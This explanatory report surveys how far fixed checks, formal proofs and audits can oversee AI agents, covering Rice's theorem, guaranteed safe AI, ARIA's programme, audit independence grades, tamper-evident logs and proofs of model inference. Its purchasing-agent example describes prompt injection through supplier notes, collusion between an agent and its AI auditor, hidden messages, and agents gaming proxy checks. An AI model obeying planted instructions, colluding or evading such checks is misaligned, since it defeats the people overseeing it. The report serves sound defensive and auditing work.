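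Learned labels for text have the same weakness. In one of Shashank's tests, two Claude models labelled the parts of emails so that a solver could check the emails against ten instructions. The models disagreed on only 1 of 189 labels, but they agreed on two others that differed from the reference labels, and one of these changed a verdict. An auditor who investigated only disagreements would have missed both.

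Even when a concept has an exact definition, it may not match the numbers that a network receives. Vehicle, a specification language for programs that contain neural networks, addresses this mismatch, which its developers call the embedding gap. Suppose a loan network receives income divided by 100,000 and repayments divided by 10,000, so that both usually lie between 0 and 1. In these units, the condition that repayments are at most 40% of income becomes:

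scaled repayments ≤ 4 × scaled income

An engineer who wrote 0.4 instead of 4 would prove the property only for applicants whose repayments are at most 4% of their income. In Vehicle, the engineer writes the property in ordinary units along with the scaling, and a compiler derives the version that the network verifier needs. Vehicle can also pass the verified property to a proof assistant for use in a proof about the whole program. Automating the conversion removes a source of human error, and it needs no learned component because scaling is arithmetic. No such formula connects pixels to the concept of a stop sign, so a specification about stop signs still needs a learned component like h.

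### Where the learned component remains

The position paper *Position* (2026) argues that these hybrids can use a learned translator and still have a sound final check if a solver or proof checker makes the decision, whereas a learned judge can offer only probabilities. Better translators would then make exact checking possible in more subjects. As evidence, the paper cites a system that solved 95.08% of miniF2F, a set of mathematics problems, with Lean checking every accepted step.

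This is convincing when the learned model proposes an answer to a question that someone has already formalized. The problems in miniF2F come with formal statements, so a high score shows that a model can find proofs but doesn't show that it can translate written rules into logic. When the model also writes the formal rule, the gatekeeper is sound only with respect to the model's version of the rule.

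The independence of a hybrid audit therefore depends on what the learned model reads and when. A policy needs translating only once. After loan officers have corrected the formula, the bank can freeze it, and the model that drafted it can affect later verdicts only through errors the officers missed. The facts, however, have to be gathered for each case. If income, repayments and guarantees come from database fields, a solver can apply the formula without a learned model. If they come from emails, a language model has to read every email first, and it may misunderstand the guarantor's promise in the same way as the agent it is checking.

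## Which requirements can be stated formally at all

A fixed check may fail to determine whether a system meets a requirement because no procedure can compute the answer, because the requirement's wording has no precise meaning, or because the answer depends on facts about the world that nobody can model. People arguing about formal verification often treat these obstacles as one, but an auditor has to deal with each differently.

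### What Rice's theorem rules out

Critics of formal verification sometimes cite a theorem that Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953. It covers any property of what a program computes (as opposed to how its text looks) that some programs have and others lack. For every such property:

no procedure can take an arbitrary program and always answer correctly whether it has the property

The proof relies on Alan Turing's result that no procedure can decide, for every program and input, whether the program ever stops. Suppose a tool could determine whether any program ever releases an unapproved payment. For any program Q and input w, we could write a new program that runs Q on w, without giving Q access to the payment system, and then releases an unapproved payment. The new program releases the payment exactly when Q stops, so the tool could be used to decide whether Q stops on w, which Turing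 showed is impossible in general. The same construction works for other properties if we replace the payment with a suitable behaviour.

The theorem concerns a single tool that must handle every program. It still allows proofs about individual programs, and engineers routinely verify functions like the payment loop with its invariant. It also allows sound tools that sometimes answer "unknown". An auditor can therefore accept only programs whose developers supply a proof. If the checker is sound, this rule excludes every unsafe program, along with some safe ones for which nobody found a proof.

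A neural network with fixed weights is much simpler than an arbitrary program. If it reads five 32-bit numbers and always finishes after the same number of steps, a computer could in principle try all 2¹⁶⁰ (about 10⁴⁸) inputs, so every question about its outputs is decidable. In practice, trying them all would take too long, and cleverer methods can too, because verifying properties of ReLU networks is NP-complete. Better algorithms and smaller networks reduce the time needed, but no improvement in computing gets around Rice's theorem for arbitrary programs.

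An agent that writes and runs its own programs is closer to the case Rice's theorem covers, because predicting what the agent will do can require predicting what any of those programs will do. A developer can avoid the need for this prediction by routing all the agent's payments through a gate that refuses any payment above 10,000 without a recorded approval. The combined system then satisfies the rule whatever the agent computes, so the proof only has to cover the gate.

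### Rules, standards and conditions that need judgement

A computer can't evaluate "customers are treated fairly" because nobody has settled what the phrase covers, not because of Rice's theorem. Lawyers know this problem as the difference between rules and standards. Drivers know before they set out what a rule such as "Do not exceed 55 miles per hour" requires, but the content of a standard such as "Do not drive at an unreasonable speed" becomes definite only when a court judges a particular driver.

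The legal scholar Louis Kaplow argued in 1992 that rules cost more to write and standards cost more to apply, so a rule is worth writing when the same situation recurs often. The same tradeoff applies to fixed checks. But replacing a standard with a rule changes what the law requires. For example, a speed limit can allow driving at 50 in thick fog and forbid driving at 60 on an empty road, while a standard that requires safe driving might do the opposite.

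Much of the law on AI consists of broad standards. Bollig (2025), in *A Brief Account of Explainability, Interpretability, and Verifiability in AI*, quotes the EU AI Act, which requires data sets to be "sufficiently representative" and a system's operation to be "sufficiently transparent". Technical norms are supposed to supply the detail, and a developer who meets them is presumed to comply with the law. But Bollig notes that these norms rarely contain formal definitions either.

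Someone therefore has to separate the conditions that code can check from those that require judgement. *Not Self-Decidable* (Rhodes, 2026) gives the example of a firm that must disclose material conflicts of interest within three business days. Code can check the dates, but deciding whether a conflict is material takes judgement. Using a language model to check the dates wastes money, but leaving materiality to code is worse, because the system then certifies compliance that nobody has assessed and the error goes unnoticed.

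Rhodes tested whether language models can do the sorting. He gathered 832 conditions from six sources, including the EU AI Act, guidance from FINRA (which oversees US brokers) and the rules of one deployed credit agent. Claude Sonnet, Claude Opus, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 each labelled every condition as either checkable by a fixed procedure or in need of judgement. With variations in the instructions and wording, this produced about 22,000 labels. (Rhodes calls checkable conditions "decidable", but only by analogy with computability.)

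He measured agreement with κ, which is 0 when two labellers agree no more often than they would by chance and 1 when they always agree. On clear cases, κ was between 0.92 and 0.99 for every pair of models. On the regulatory text, it fell to between 0.20 and 0.50. At least one of the four models dissented on 65% of the AI Act's conditions, 52% of FINRA's and 33% of the credit agent's. Those shares depend partly on the number of models. With three models, they were 54%, 43% and 22%.

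Much of the disagreement seems to be about where to draw the line. GPT-4o called 41 of the 231 regulatory conditions checkable and Llama called 145 checkable, yet all but two of GPT-4o's were also among Llama's. An auditor might hope to solve the problem by choosing the most cautious model, but a model that is cautious on one set of rules can be reckless on another:

| Model | Regulatory text: judgement conditions called checkable | Regulatory text: checkable conditions sent to a judge | Credit agent's rules: judgement conditions called checkable |
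|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 1% | 74% | 71% |
| Claude Opus | 6% | 54% | 29% |
| Claude Sonnet | 22% | 12% | 62% |
| Llama 3.1 | 37% | 24% | 46% |

The credit agent's rules probably misled the models because they sound mechanical. One forbids the agent to set the field `customer_consent_logged` to true without explicit consent. The agent writes that field itself, so looking it up wouldn't verify that the customer consented, even though the name suggests it would.

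More detailed instructions made the models agree more often without making them reliable. Adding a decision procedure and eight worked examples cut the share of contested AI Act conditions from 65% to 34%. Across both regulatory sources, the models became unanimous on 71 contested conditions, but only 58% of those labels were correct. Labeling all 71 conditions checkable would have been correct 75% of the time. When Rhodes used eight different but equally correct examples, 76% of the new unanimous labels were correct.

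Rhodes argues that the models are making mistakes, and not just reflecting real ambiguity, partly because they gave confident and opposite answers. This is weak evidence, since his instructions forbade them to hedge. Opus's inconsistency is stronger evidence. When a fixed template reworded the conditions without changing their meaning, Opus reversed its label on 33% of the contested ones and 5% of the clear ones, though Llama showed no such difference.

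### A test that changes the record

Rhodes proposes to judge a condition by the check it leads to, because the models' labels are unreliable. In his procedure, COVER, the conditions that all four models call checkable go first. A model then writes a check for each, consisting of some facts to read from the agent's record and a rule that combines them. COVER admits the condition only if the check passes four tests:

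- It must not hand the whole question back to a model, for example by reading a single "fact" called `disclosure_is_adequate`.
- It must read fields that the agent cannot write.
- Its result must change when someone changes a relevant fact in the record.
- Its result must stay the same when a program rewords the record without changing the facts.

The check for the three-day deadline would read two timestamps. It should pass a disclosure made on the second day and fail one made on the fifth, however the surrounding text is worded.

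Rhodes first tried a simpler rule that admitted a check if it agreed with a language model acting as a reference judge. Checks that agreed with the judge on practice cases also tended to agree on new ones, but they were hardly more likely to come from checkable conditions. The judge had the same blind spots as the models that had sorted the conditions.

COVER did somewhat better, though not well. On the credit agent's 73 conditions, tested with 36 invented records, it admitted 20, three of them wrongly. Unanimity among the four models admitted 41, seven of them wrongly. COVER's admissions were correct 85% of the time and unanimity's 83%, but 20 admissions are too few to show that the difference is real. COVER also missed Rhodes's target of beating unanimity's precision while saving a similar number of calls to a judge.

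Some checks that depend on judgement passed because a model still reads the facts from each record. One relied on whether the agent "gave restructuring advice". The model answered this consistently, so the check passed the rewording test, but deciding what counts as advice takes judgement. A check can also pass all four tests while covering only part of its condition, as happened with a three-clause obligation.

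These results are limited because a language model assigned the reference labels for the regulatory text, and the figures for the credit agent's judgement conditions rest on only 24 conditions. When one person labelled 53 FINRA rules, the models' agreement was again low, with κ between 0.34 and 0.48, but every model erred towards caution instead of leaning in opposite directions. GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 also date from 2024, and the strongest models of 2026 may do better.

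The labels give a rough idea of how much fixed checks could cover. About two thirds of the conditions counted as checkable, both in the regulatory text (153 of 231) and in the credit agent's rules (49 of 73). Yet the human annotator judged only 20 of the 53 whole rules checkable, perhaps partly because a rule often contains several conditions. If a rule has three conditions, and each has a two-thirds chance of being checkable, all three are checkable only about 30% of the time. An auditor could then use fixed checks for most conditions but for few complete rules.

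Rhodes also says the sorting recurs on every action, too often for people to do it. But he treats checkability as a property of the condition, not the case, so a firm can store each answer and reuse it until the rule changes. At two minutes per condition, one person could sort 5,000 in about 170 hours. People will disagree about some conditions too, but the firm can record who decided and why.

### Fairness and deception

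Writing more precise definitions is not always enough, because precise definitions of the same word can conflict, as the loan agent's two fairness tests do. Suppose 80% of one group and 50% of the other can afford the loan, and the agent approves exactly those who can. Applicants with the same finances get the same answer, but the groups' approval rates differ by 30 percentage points when the limit is five. To pass both tests, the agent would have to refuse people who can afford the loan or approve people who cannot. A solver can detect the conflict, but a legislature or the bank has to decide which test takes priority.

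Deception is difficult to state formally for another reason. A lie is usually defined as a statement that the speaker believes is false and makes in order to mislead. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) points out that a requirement about what an AI system "believes" needs a reliable way to extract its beliefs, which is difficult when nobody understands how the model works.

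An auditor can avoid this problem by looking for false statements instead of lies. If the agent tells a customer that the cheaper loan is unavailable, a fixed check can compare that claim with the bank's product list. The check does not show whether the agent lied or read an outdated copy of the list, but the customer needs a correction either way. It would miss a misleading truth, such as answering a customer who asked which loan was cheaper with "many customers choose the larger loan".

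### The guaranteed safe AI proposal

Some requirements are precise but concern what happens after the system acts. "Never release a payment above the limit" is about outputs, whereas "never approve a loan that leads the customer to default" is about consequences. Dalrymple and his sixteen co-authors, who include the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, want to bring consequences within reach of proof. Their approach, guaranteed safe AI, has three parts:

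- A world model describes mathematically how the system's outputs affect the world, including what is uncertain.
- A safety specification states which effects are acceptable.
- A verifier produces a quantitative guarantee that the system meets the specification according to the world model.

For a loan agent, the world model might describe how often incomes fall and by how much. The specification might cap the chance of default at 1%, and the verifier would have to show that every loan the agent can approve stays within the cap.

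Dalrymple and colleagues rank ways of building each part by how much safety they would provide. World models range from a trained simulator that nobody can inspect, through models that human experts have fully audited, to models proved to follow from the laws of physics. The most demanding specification would encode everything people might want in every context, but the group also accepts specifications that use neural networks to recognise hard concepts. These specifications raise the same problem as the learned stop-sign detector, because the proof covers only what the network recognises.

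The guarantee also depends on how long the world model stays accurate. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a policy proved safe for n steps is safe in reality with probability at least:

(1 − ε)ⁿ

With an error rate of one in a thousand per step, the chance of no errors is 99% over ten steps but only 37% over a thousand. To guarantee a 99% chance over a thousand steps, the error rate must be about one in 100,000. An agent that acts for months would need an extremely accurate model.

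### Can anyone model people and biology?

In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024), Andrew Dickson argues that such accuracy is out of reach for the threats that matter most. One of his examples is the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021. Engineers had used a formal tool to rule out certain faults in its software, but they had no proof that the rover would land safely. By one analysis he cites, software accounts for about 20% of the risk of failure on Mars missions.

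Biology is much harder to model than a landing. Dickson argues that to predict exactly how a new virus would affect a person, researchers would have to simulate a human body, with about 36 trillion cells, for years. One of the most advanced cell simulations of 2022 covered a single, deliberately minimal cell for 20 minutes. Researchers also lack the data to start such a simulation. Google researchers' map of about a millionth of a human brain took up 1.4 petabytes. In his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds similarly objects that these proposals require something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology.

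Supporters can reply that the useful questions are narrower. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest DNA synthesisers that provably cannot make certain pathogens, which requires comparing sequences with a list rather than simulating a human body. This is a good reply for known pathogens, but it replaces "harmful" with "on the list", so a dangerous sequence that nobody has listed would pass.

For human behaviour, the group proposes to specify a set of possible actions, without probabilities, and prove that the property holds for all of them. This works well when safety does not depend on what people do. A proof about a payment gate can let customers type anything, because no message changes the limit. The approach works badly for advice, because if customers may do anything, some of their actions will end in harm whatever the agent says. A useful proof would have to exclude foolish responses to the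 advice, and someone would then need evidence that real customers never make them.

Dalrymple and colleagues also argue that an AI system dangerous enough to carry out complicated plans reliably would show that accurate world models are possible. This does not quite follow, because people might be unable to inspect the system's own model, and because a proof of safety has to cover every plan, whereas an attacker needs only one that works. They argue more convincingly that every approach to safety rests on assumptions, which a world model at least makes explicit. That is a reason to prefer explicit models, but not to expect strong guarantees from them.

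Part of the dispute is about the word "guarantee". Dalrymple and colleagues note that a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, and that better theory later cut the rate to below 0.4% per decade. Dickson accepts that engineering models are valuable but says they give estimates rather than guarantees. He takes the proposal to promise a zero failure rate, but its definition of a guarantee also allows an estimated upper limit on the probability of harm. An auditor could use such an estimate if it came with its assumptions, but should not treat it as a proof.

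In the talk *Provably Safe AI*, the physicist Max Tegmark describes a case with no such uncertainty. His group trained a network to add numbers, used an automatic tool to turn the learned algorithm into Python, and proved in Dafny that the algorithm adds all numbers correctly. He calls this a toy example, and addition is unusual in having an exact specification. Tegmark also argues that the law should forbid artificial general intelligence without quantitative safety bounds, as it forbids untested drugs. But drug companies get their bounds from clinical trials, so the comparison supports measurement at least as much as proof.

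### How ARIA's programme changed

The largest test of these ideas is Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme at ARIA, which Dalrymple originally directed. ARIA planned to combine scientific world models with proofs to build a "gatekeeper", an AI system that would assess and reduce the risks of other AI agents. Research teams would then try the gatekeeper in areas such as energy networks and clinical trials.

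The programme has since dropped or postponed much of this plan. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple says he stopped an £18 million competition to develop the machine learning because frontier models were improving so fast that he expected many of the necessary abilities to arrive without the programme's help. ARIA later cancelled the planned second phase of work on physical applications. It says on its programme page, *Safeguarded AI*, that rapid progress falsified the hypothesis that high-risk AI "might not be made openly available".

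Nora Ammann, who now directs the programme, set out the new plan in May 2026. Ammann explains in *Safeguarded AI* that the £18 million went into open-source tools for modelling and proof, and that international agreement on a gatekeeper had become less likely. The first applications are in cybersecurity. In the current funding call, ARIA asks teams to build security-critical software with machine-checked proofs, and a separate team will attack each system. The programme ends in late 2027, so there is little evidence yet of how well the new plan works.

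ARIA attributes these changes to the speed of AI progress and to politics, not to a failure of world modelling, so they do not show that Dickson was right. But the programme has moved towards the problems he considers feasible. A world model for software mainly describes the machine it runs on and what an attacker can do, and engineers can write down both. For fields such as climate science and epidemiology, Ammann suggests that verification may have to aim for consistency instead of correctness. A proof could then show that a model's parts do not contradict each other, but not that its predictions are true.

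### Which audit questions a fixed check can settle

Most audit questions contain a part that a fixed check can settle, and the size of that part varies greatly:

| Audit question | What a fixed check can settle | What limits it |
|---|---|---|
| Did the agent pay more than 10,000 without a recorded approval? | The whole question | Gaps in the record |
| Does a small network's risk score ever fall when the payment rises? | The whole question, if the verifier finishes | Computing time |
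| Will this program ever leak a password? | Programs that come with a proof | Rice's theorem |
| Did the firm disclose material conflicts within three days? | The dates | The meaning of "material" |
| Does the agent treat customers fairly? | Whichever tests someone has chosen | The choice of tests |
| Could this DNA order be dangerous? | Matches with a list of known threats | Knowledge of biology |
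| Will this advice harm the customer? | Very little | The meaning of "harm" and knowledge of the customer's life |

An auditor can often replace a requirement about consequences with one about outputs. Instead of "never harm a borrower", the bank could require that repayments never exceed 40% of income, which a few lines of code can enforce. Dalrymple and colleagues warn that such substitutes tend to fail when a system optimises against them. A loan agent rewarded for sales might learn to offer loans with repayments of 39% in the first year and 60% in the second. If the check covers only the first year, these loans will all pass, and the bank will learn of the problem only if someone looks at what happened to the borrowers.

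## One agent audited with fixed checks, tamper-evident records and people

Ghanem and Al-Bander work through an audit that needs both fixed checks and judgement. The audited system is an AI agent that checks a company's purchases. For each purchase, the agent compares the order, the supplier's invoice and the warehouse's receipt for the goods. If they disagree, it raises an exception for staff to investigate. An auditor has to find out whether any exceptions went missing, which could happen in four ways:

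- A note from a supplier contains a hidden instruction, and the agent obeys it and suppresses an exception.
- Someone submits the same invoice twice, with different payee details the second time.
- An employee who operates the system rewrites the exception log.
- The agent and an AI auditor secretly coordinate to suppress a finding.

The example exists only on paper, so the speeds given here for each check are rough estimates.

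### Four faults and the checks that catch them

The duplicate invoice is the easiest to catch. Suppose the company ordered 40 laptops at 900 each and received all 40, so it owes 36,000. A second invoice for 36,000 then arrives with a new number and a new bank account. This breaks a simple rule:

total invoiced for an order ≤ quantity received × agreed price

Another rule can compare the bank account on the invoice with the one on file. At 3 milliseconds per invoice, about what AgentSpec's rules took, checking 10,000 invoices would take half a minute. The result is certain as long as the database fields are correct, but we can be less sure of that if a learned model read them from scanned invoices.

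A fixed check can also detect a rewritten log. If the logging software regularly sends a cryptographic fingerprint of the log to an outside party, any later change to those records produces a mismatch that a computer can find in seconds, whichever model the auditor uses. However, the check cannot detect an entry that was false from the start.

Hidden instructions are harder, because text that fools one model tends to fool others in the same family. Ghanem and Al-Bander would have another vendor's model repeat the agent's work, which might take seconds or minutes per invoice. They treat detection as probabilistic because that model could be fooled too. This seems too pessimistic for numerical mismatches. A rule engine can repeat the matching using quantities and prices while ignoring the notes, so no instruction can influence it and it will find a suppressed mismatch every time. Only exceptions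 that took judgement, such as a vaguely described service, still depend on the second model.

To keep the agent and the auditor from coordinating, the company can make sure they share no vendor or tools. Checking this is mostly paperwork, and someone has to repeat it whenever either system changes. Two agents could still hide messages in ordinary-looking text, and no fixed check can rule that out. But collusion can't affect findings that rest on a rule engine alone, because a rule engine cannot collude.

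### Three grades and the weakest link

Professional codes usually treat an auditor as either independent or not. Ghanem and Al-Bander instead grade three kinds of independence from 0 to 3:

| Grade | Who controls the auditor | What it shares with the audited system | Who could alter the evidence undetected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The agent or its operators | The same model, tools and hosting | The agent itself |
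| 1 | Another team in the same reporting line | Tools, guardrails or hosting, with a different model version | The operator or the provider |
| 2 | A separate firm that the company pays | At most a cloud host | A provider that invents records before signing them |
| 3 | A body that a third party appoints and pays | No learned component, and a separate data path | Someone who breaks the secure hardware |

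If either side refuses to disclose which models and tools it uses, the middle grade cannot exceed 1. The overall grade is the lowest of the three, because an attacker can target the weakest point. For example, an auditor appointed by a regulator gets an overall grade of 0 if it runs the audited company's model on the agent's own account of events.

Existing rules deal mainly with who controls the auditor. New York City requires independent bias audits of automated hiring tools, but it defines independence only in terms of the auditor's interests. The EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to keep logs automatically, but does not require them to be tamper-evident.

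### Where the 5.9% comes from

Ghanem and Al-Bander also calculate how likely an audit is to catch and report a fault that the agent missed. For an internal audit that uses a second agent built on the same model, they assume that each agent misses 10% of faults and that a common cause accounts for 90% of those misses. The common cause therefore makes both agents miss 9% of all faults. Each agent's remaining misses, 1% of all faults, fall among the other 91%, where its miss rate is 0.01/0.91, or 1.1%. This gives:

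chance that both miss = 0.09 + 0.91 × 0.011² ≈ 0.0901

Out of 1,000 faults, the first agent misses 100 and the second misses about 90 of those, so the second catches 9.9% of what the first missed. The internal team is assumed to report only 60% of what its agent finds, and 60% of 9.9% is 5.9%.

The same method gives these results for other audits (the grades are in the order of the previous table):

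| Audit | Grades | Hidden instruction | Duplicate invoice | Rewritten log | Coordination |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internal team, same model, provider's logs | 1, 0, 1 | 5.9% | 5.9% | 0% | 0% |
| External firm, same model, signed logs | 2, 0, 2 | 8.9% | 8.9% | 90.0% | 8.9% |
| External firm, another vendor's model, signed logs | 2, 2, 2 | 45.8% | 45.8% | 90.0% | 45.8% |
| Internal team, other models and fixed checks, secure hardware | 1, 3, 3 | 51.6% | 60.0% | 60.0% | 51.6% |
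| External firm, other models and fixed checks, secure hardware | 2, 3, 3 | 77.3% | 90.0% | 90.0% | 77.3% |

In the last two rows, the fixed rule catches every duplicate invoice. The figures stay below 100% because the model assumes an external firm reports 90% of what it finds and an internal team reports 60%.

Ghanem and Al-Bander chose these inputs rather than measuring them. The 5.9% falls to 2.0% if the common cause accounts for 95% of misses and the team reports 40% of its findings, and rises to 15.7% if both figures are 80%. The calculation also leaves out any faults that the human team finds for itself. It ignores false alarms too, so an auditor that flagged every invoice would get an excellent score.

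The assumption about common causes is the most doubtful. A share of 90% corresponds to a correlation of 0.89 between the two agents' misses. Kohli found that nine judges from seven model families were worth roughly two independent votes. Ghanem and Al-Bander infer from this a correlation of about 0.44 for different models, although the judges' task was very unlike auditing. If two copies of one model were no more alike than those judges, the internal team would report about 30% of the faults in the first two columns. The copies are presumably more alike, but nobody knows by how much.

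The zeros follow from the assumption that neither a rewritten log nor coordination leaves a usable trace in the provider's ordinary logs, so they do not depend on either of these inputs. The assumption is reasonable for log rewriting by an operator who can change every record, but less reasonable for coordination. METR was able to study how the agents coordinated in July 2026 from their transcripts, even though some tool calls in them were spoofed.

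The results for the strongest audits are also uncertain, because they rest on the assumption that using several vendors' models with a fixed check cuts the common-cause share to 5%, a figure from safety standards for electronics. If the fixed check gets no credit for faults it cannot examine, the external firm's result falls from 77.3% to 45.8%. The external firm's audit still does much better than the internal audit, but no better than an audit with another vendor's model and signed logs.

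The weakest-link rule can also misrank audits in the model. The internal team with other models and fixed checks gets an overall grade of 1, yet it does better on its worst fault (51.6%) than the external firm with three grades of 2 (45.8%). Averaging the grades would be worse, because the average overstates an audit's worst-case performance in 92% of the 64 combinations, while the minimum does so in 27%. A company choosing an auditor should therefore look at all three grades, which Ghanem and Al-Bander require auditors to publish.

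### How an auditor knows that the records are real

To make a log tamper-evident, software computes a fingerprint of each record, combines the fingerprints in pairs, and repeats the pairing until one remains. It signs this last fingerprint, called the root, and sends it to an outside witness. Changing any old record would change the root. To confirm that a record is in a log of a million, the auditor needs only about 20 other fingerprints, because 2²⁰ is just over a million. A similar calculation shows that today's log extends yesterday's without altering it.

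A provider could still invent a record and then sign it, but attested hardware makes this harder. Some processors can run a program in an isolated area, take a fingerprint of its code and settings, and sign a report with a key that the manufacturer built in. The auditor compares that fingerprint with a published one and confirms that the key used to sign the log belongs to the isolated program. An operator outside the isolated area then cannot forge a record.

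Attestation requires trusting the chip maker. Song (2026) points out in *FlashProve-Next* that the guarantee depends on the vendor's keys and firmware, and on the chip's resistance to attacks that extract secrets from physical signals. It also works only on particular processors, which do not include Google's TPUs or Amazon's Trainium chips. Even on sound hardware, attestation shows which code ran, not whether it behaved well. Ghanem and Al-Bander mention a package of safety rules that loaded without any warning that most of its rules were missing, and attesting the package would not have revealed the problem.

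A genuine, unaltered record may also be incomplete. Ghanem and Al-Bander therefore want each important record to state whether the observation finished, which population it came from, and what it excluded and why. Without this statement, the auditor may draw conclusions only about what the record contains. For example, a signed log of 9,800 invoices is no evidence about 200 others that the company paid by another route. The auditor could find that gap with another fixed check that compares the log with the bank's list of payments.

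Crude completeness checks, such as comparing only page lengths, can miss most changes. In the register of public web addresses that Ghanem and Al-Bander cite, 298 pages changed between readings, but 294 of them kept the same length.

### Proving which model ran

The provider may run a cheaper model than the one the auditor tested. A signed receipt from the provider does not rule this out, because the provider is the one who might be cheating. *TOPLOC* (Ong et al.) describes a check that stores 258 bytes about the model's internal activity for every 32 tokens and is much faster than running the model. But the checker needs a copy of the weights, which providers of closed models do not share.

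Cryptographic proofs remove that need. The provider first publishes a fingerprint of the weights, called a commitment. With each answer it then supplies a proof that the committed weights produced that answer from that input. These proofs rely on the fact that checking a calculation can take much less work than doing it. For example, to check a claimed matrix product C = AB, a verifier can pick a random vector r and test whether:

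C·r = A·(B·r)

If C is wrong, the two sides differ for almost every r. For 5,000-by-5,000 matrices, the test takes 75 million multiplications, compared with 125 billion to compute the full product by the ordinary method. Proof systems apply related random tests to every step of a model's calculation, arranged so that the verifier does not need the weights.

These proofs have become much faster to produce. According to *Sable* (Solberg, 2026), the best systems in 2024 could prove an inference by a model with up to 13 billion parameters in under fifteen minutes. Sable proves a 32-billion-parameter model's work on 4,096 tokens in 92.5 seconds on one GPU, at a cost of about 6.4 cents. Producing the proof still takes about 50 times as long as running the model. Checking it takes 19 seconds on one processor core. Per parameter and token, Sable is 40 to 64 times faster than the 2024 system, though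 part of the gain comes from a newer GPU.

At that price, proving 10,000 invoices of 4,096 tokens each would cost $640 and take one GPU nearly 11 days. The auditor could instead demand proofs for a random sample. If the provider had used another model on 1% of the invoices, a sample of 300 would include at least one of them with 95% probability (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰). Proving the sample would cost about $19 and take about eight hours. The provider could not produce a valid proof for an invoice processed by the other model unless both models had given exactly the same answer. Sampling works only if the answers are already in a tamper-evident log when the auditor draws the sample.

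Sable has two main limitations. Each proof reveals a little about the weights, and about 19,000 proofs would be enough to reconstruct them, so Sable suits only models whose weights are already public. Its proofs also cover only a version of the model that uses whole numbers throughout, because floating-point results can vary with the order of operations. The company has to run this version for the proof to apply. On ordinary text, this version's next token differed from the original model's at 13.7% of positions, though its score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test, fell only from 83.2% to 81.8%.

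FlashProve, a system from Anthropic, hides the weights and has handled a version of Meta's Llama 4 that has 400.7 billion parameters and uses about 16 billion for each token. But by default, each proof checks only one token. *Maverick* (2026) reports that a proof took 58.8 seconds to produce on a high-end GPU after a prompt of 1,024 tokens, and about 21 seconds to verify. Maverick requires much less computation because the server only runs the model and the client checks the work as it arrives.

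Song's system is designed to leave the provider's usual floating-point software unchanged. It produces a proof by checking random samples of the calculation, with an allowance for rounding. One proof, for a model with 0.6 billion parameters, took 450 seconds on a GPU. At the default settings, a provider could replace just under half of the tokens in every answer and still pass. The checks should expose a provider that swaps the whole model, but the purchasing agent's decision may depend on one word, "match" or "exception", which the provider could change and still pass. Stricter settings take more computation and still allow some tampering.

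Even a perfect proof shows only that the committed model ran on the recorded input and produced the recorded answer, not that the answer was acceptable. If a supplier's hidden instruction causes the agent to suppress an exception, the proof will still be valid, and the duplicate invoice may be paid.

### What stays with people

Ghanem argues that people keep three functions however good the independent checks become: deciding what the system should do, answering for the outcome, and halting the system. None of these requires a person to approve every action. He distinguishes five levels of autonomy:

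- Level 0: a person does the work.
- Level 1: the machine advises and a person acts.
- Level 2: the machine acts after a person approves each action.
- Level 3: the machine acts within limits set in advance, while a person can stop it and reviews a sample.
- Level 4: the machine acts alone, and people find out afterwards or not at all.

An action may move up this scale if there is an independent check on it, preferably a fixed one. A learned check counts only if measurements have shown that it doesn't miss the same things the machine does. Ghanem also considers how much harm a mistake could do, whether anyone can undo it, how urgent the decision is, and whether an attacker could influence it.

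He wrote these rules for software security, but they also fit the purchasing agent. At level 3, it could hold a suspicious invoice for a day, because staff can easily release it. A large payment belongs at level 2 even after passing the fixed checks, because the company has time to review the payment and may never recover the money. Only people may change how large a price difference the agent can ignore, because that changes the specification.

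Moving everything to level 2 might not be safer. At one minute each, 10,000 approvals would take 167 hours, and people who rarely see a mistake tend to stop looking for one. Ghanem predicts that at high volumes, reviewing a sample of reversible actions will catch more errors than approving each one, but nobody has tested this directly. He also recommends that reviewers record their own judgement before seeing the machine's result, and that someone plant known faults to test whether reviewers are paying attention.

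Of the three functions, answering for the outcome depends most clearly on law, and Ghanem acknowledges that a jurisdiction could arrange this differently. Current rules place responsibility on a natural or legal person, so a company can answer instead of an individual. The EU AI Act also requires that people be able to oversee and stop high-risk systems. Those duties begin in December 2027 for the uses the Act lists, which include assessing people's creditworthiness but probably not matching invoices.

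People's role in deciding the specification doesn't depend on the law or the limits of current tools. A better model might notice that the purchasing rules don't cover deposits paid before delivery, and suggest a sensible rule. But whether to accept the risk of paying early is up to the company, because it is the company's money. Ghanem argues that the company is entitled to make this decision even if a model might make a better one. The company could let a model write the rules, but it would still be deciding how much to delegate.

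The need for people to halt the system depends most on the limits of present tools. An attacker who has corrupted the model may have corrupted every check that runs on it, so something outside the model must be able to stop it. A fixed program could do this in some cases, for example by blocking all payments once the day's total exceeds a limit, and would react faster than any employee. People are still needed to set the limit and to recognise dangers that nobody wrote a rule for, though better independent tools could take over more of the work of recognising dangers. Until then, the people who can halt the agent need practice, so Ghanem recommends regular drills that measure how long they take to stop it.
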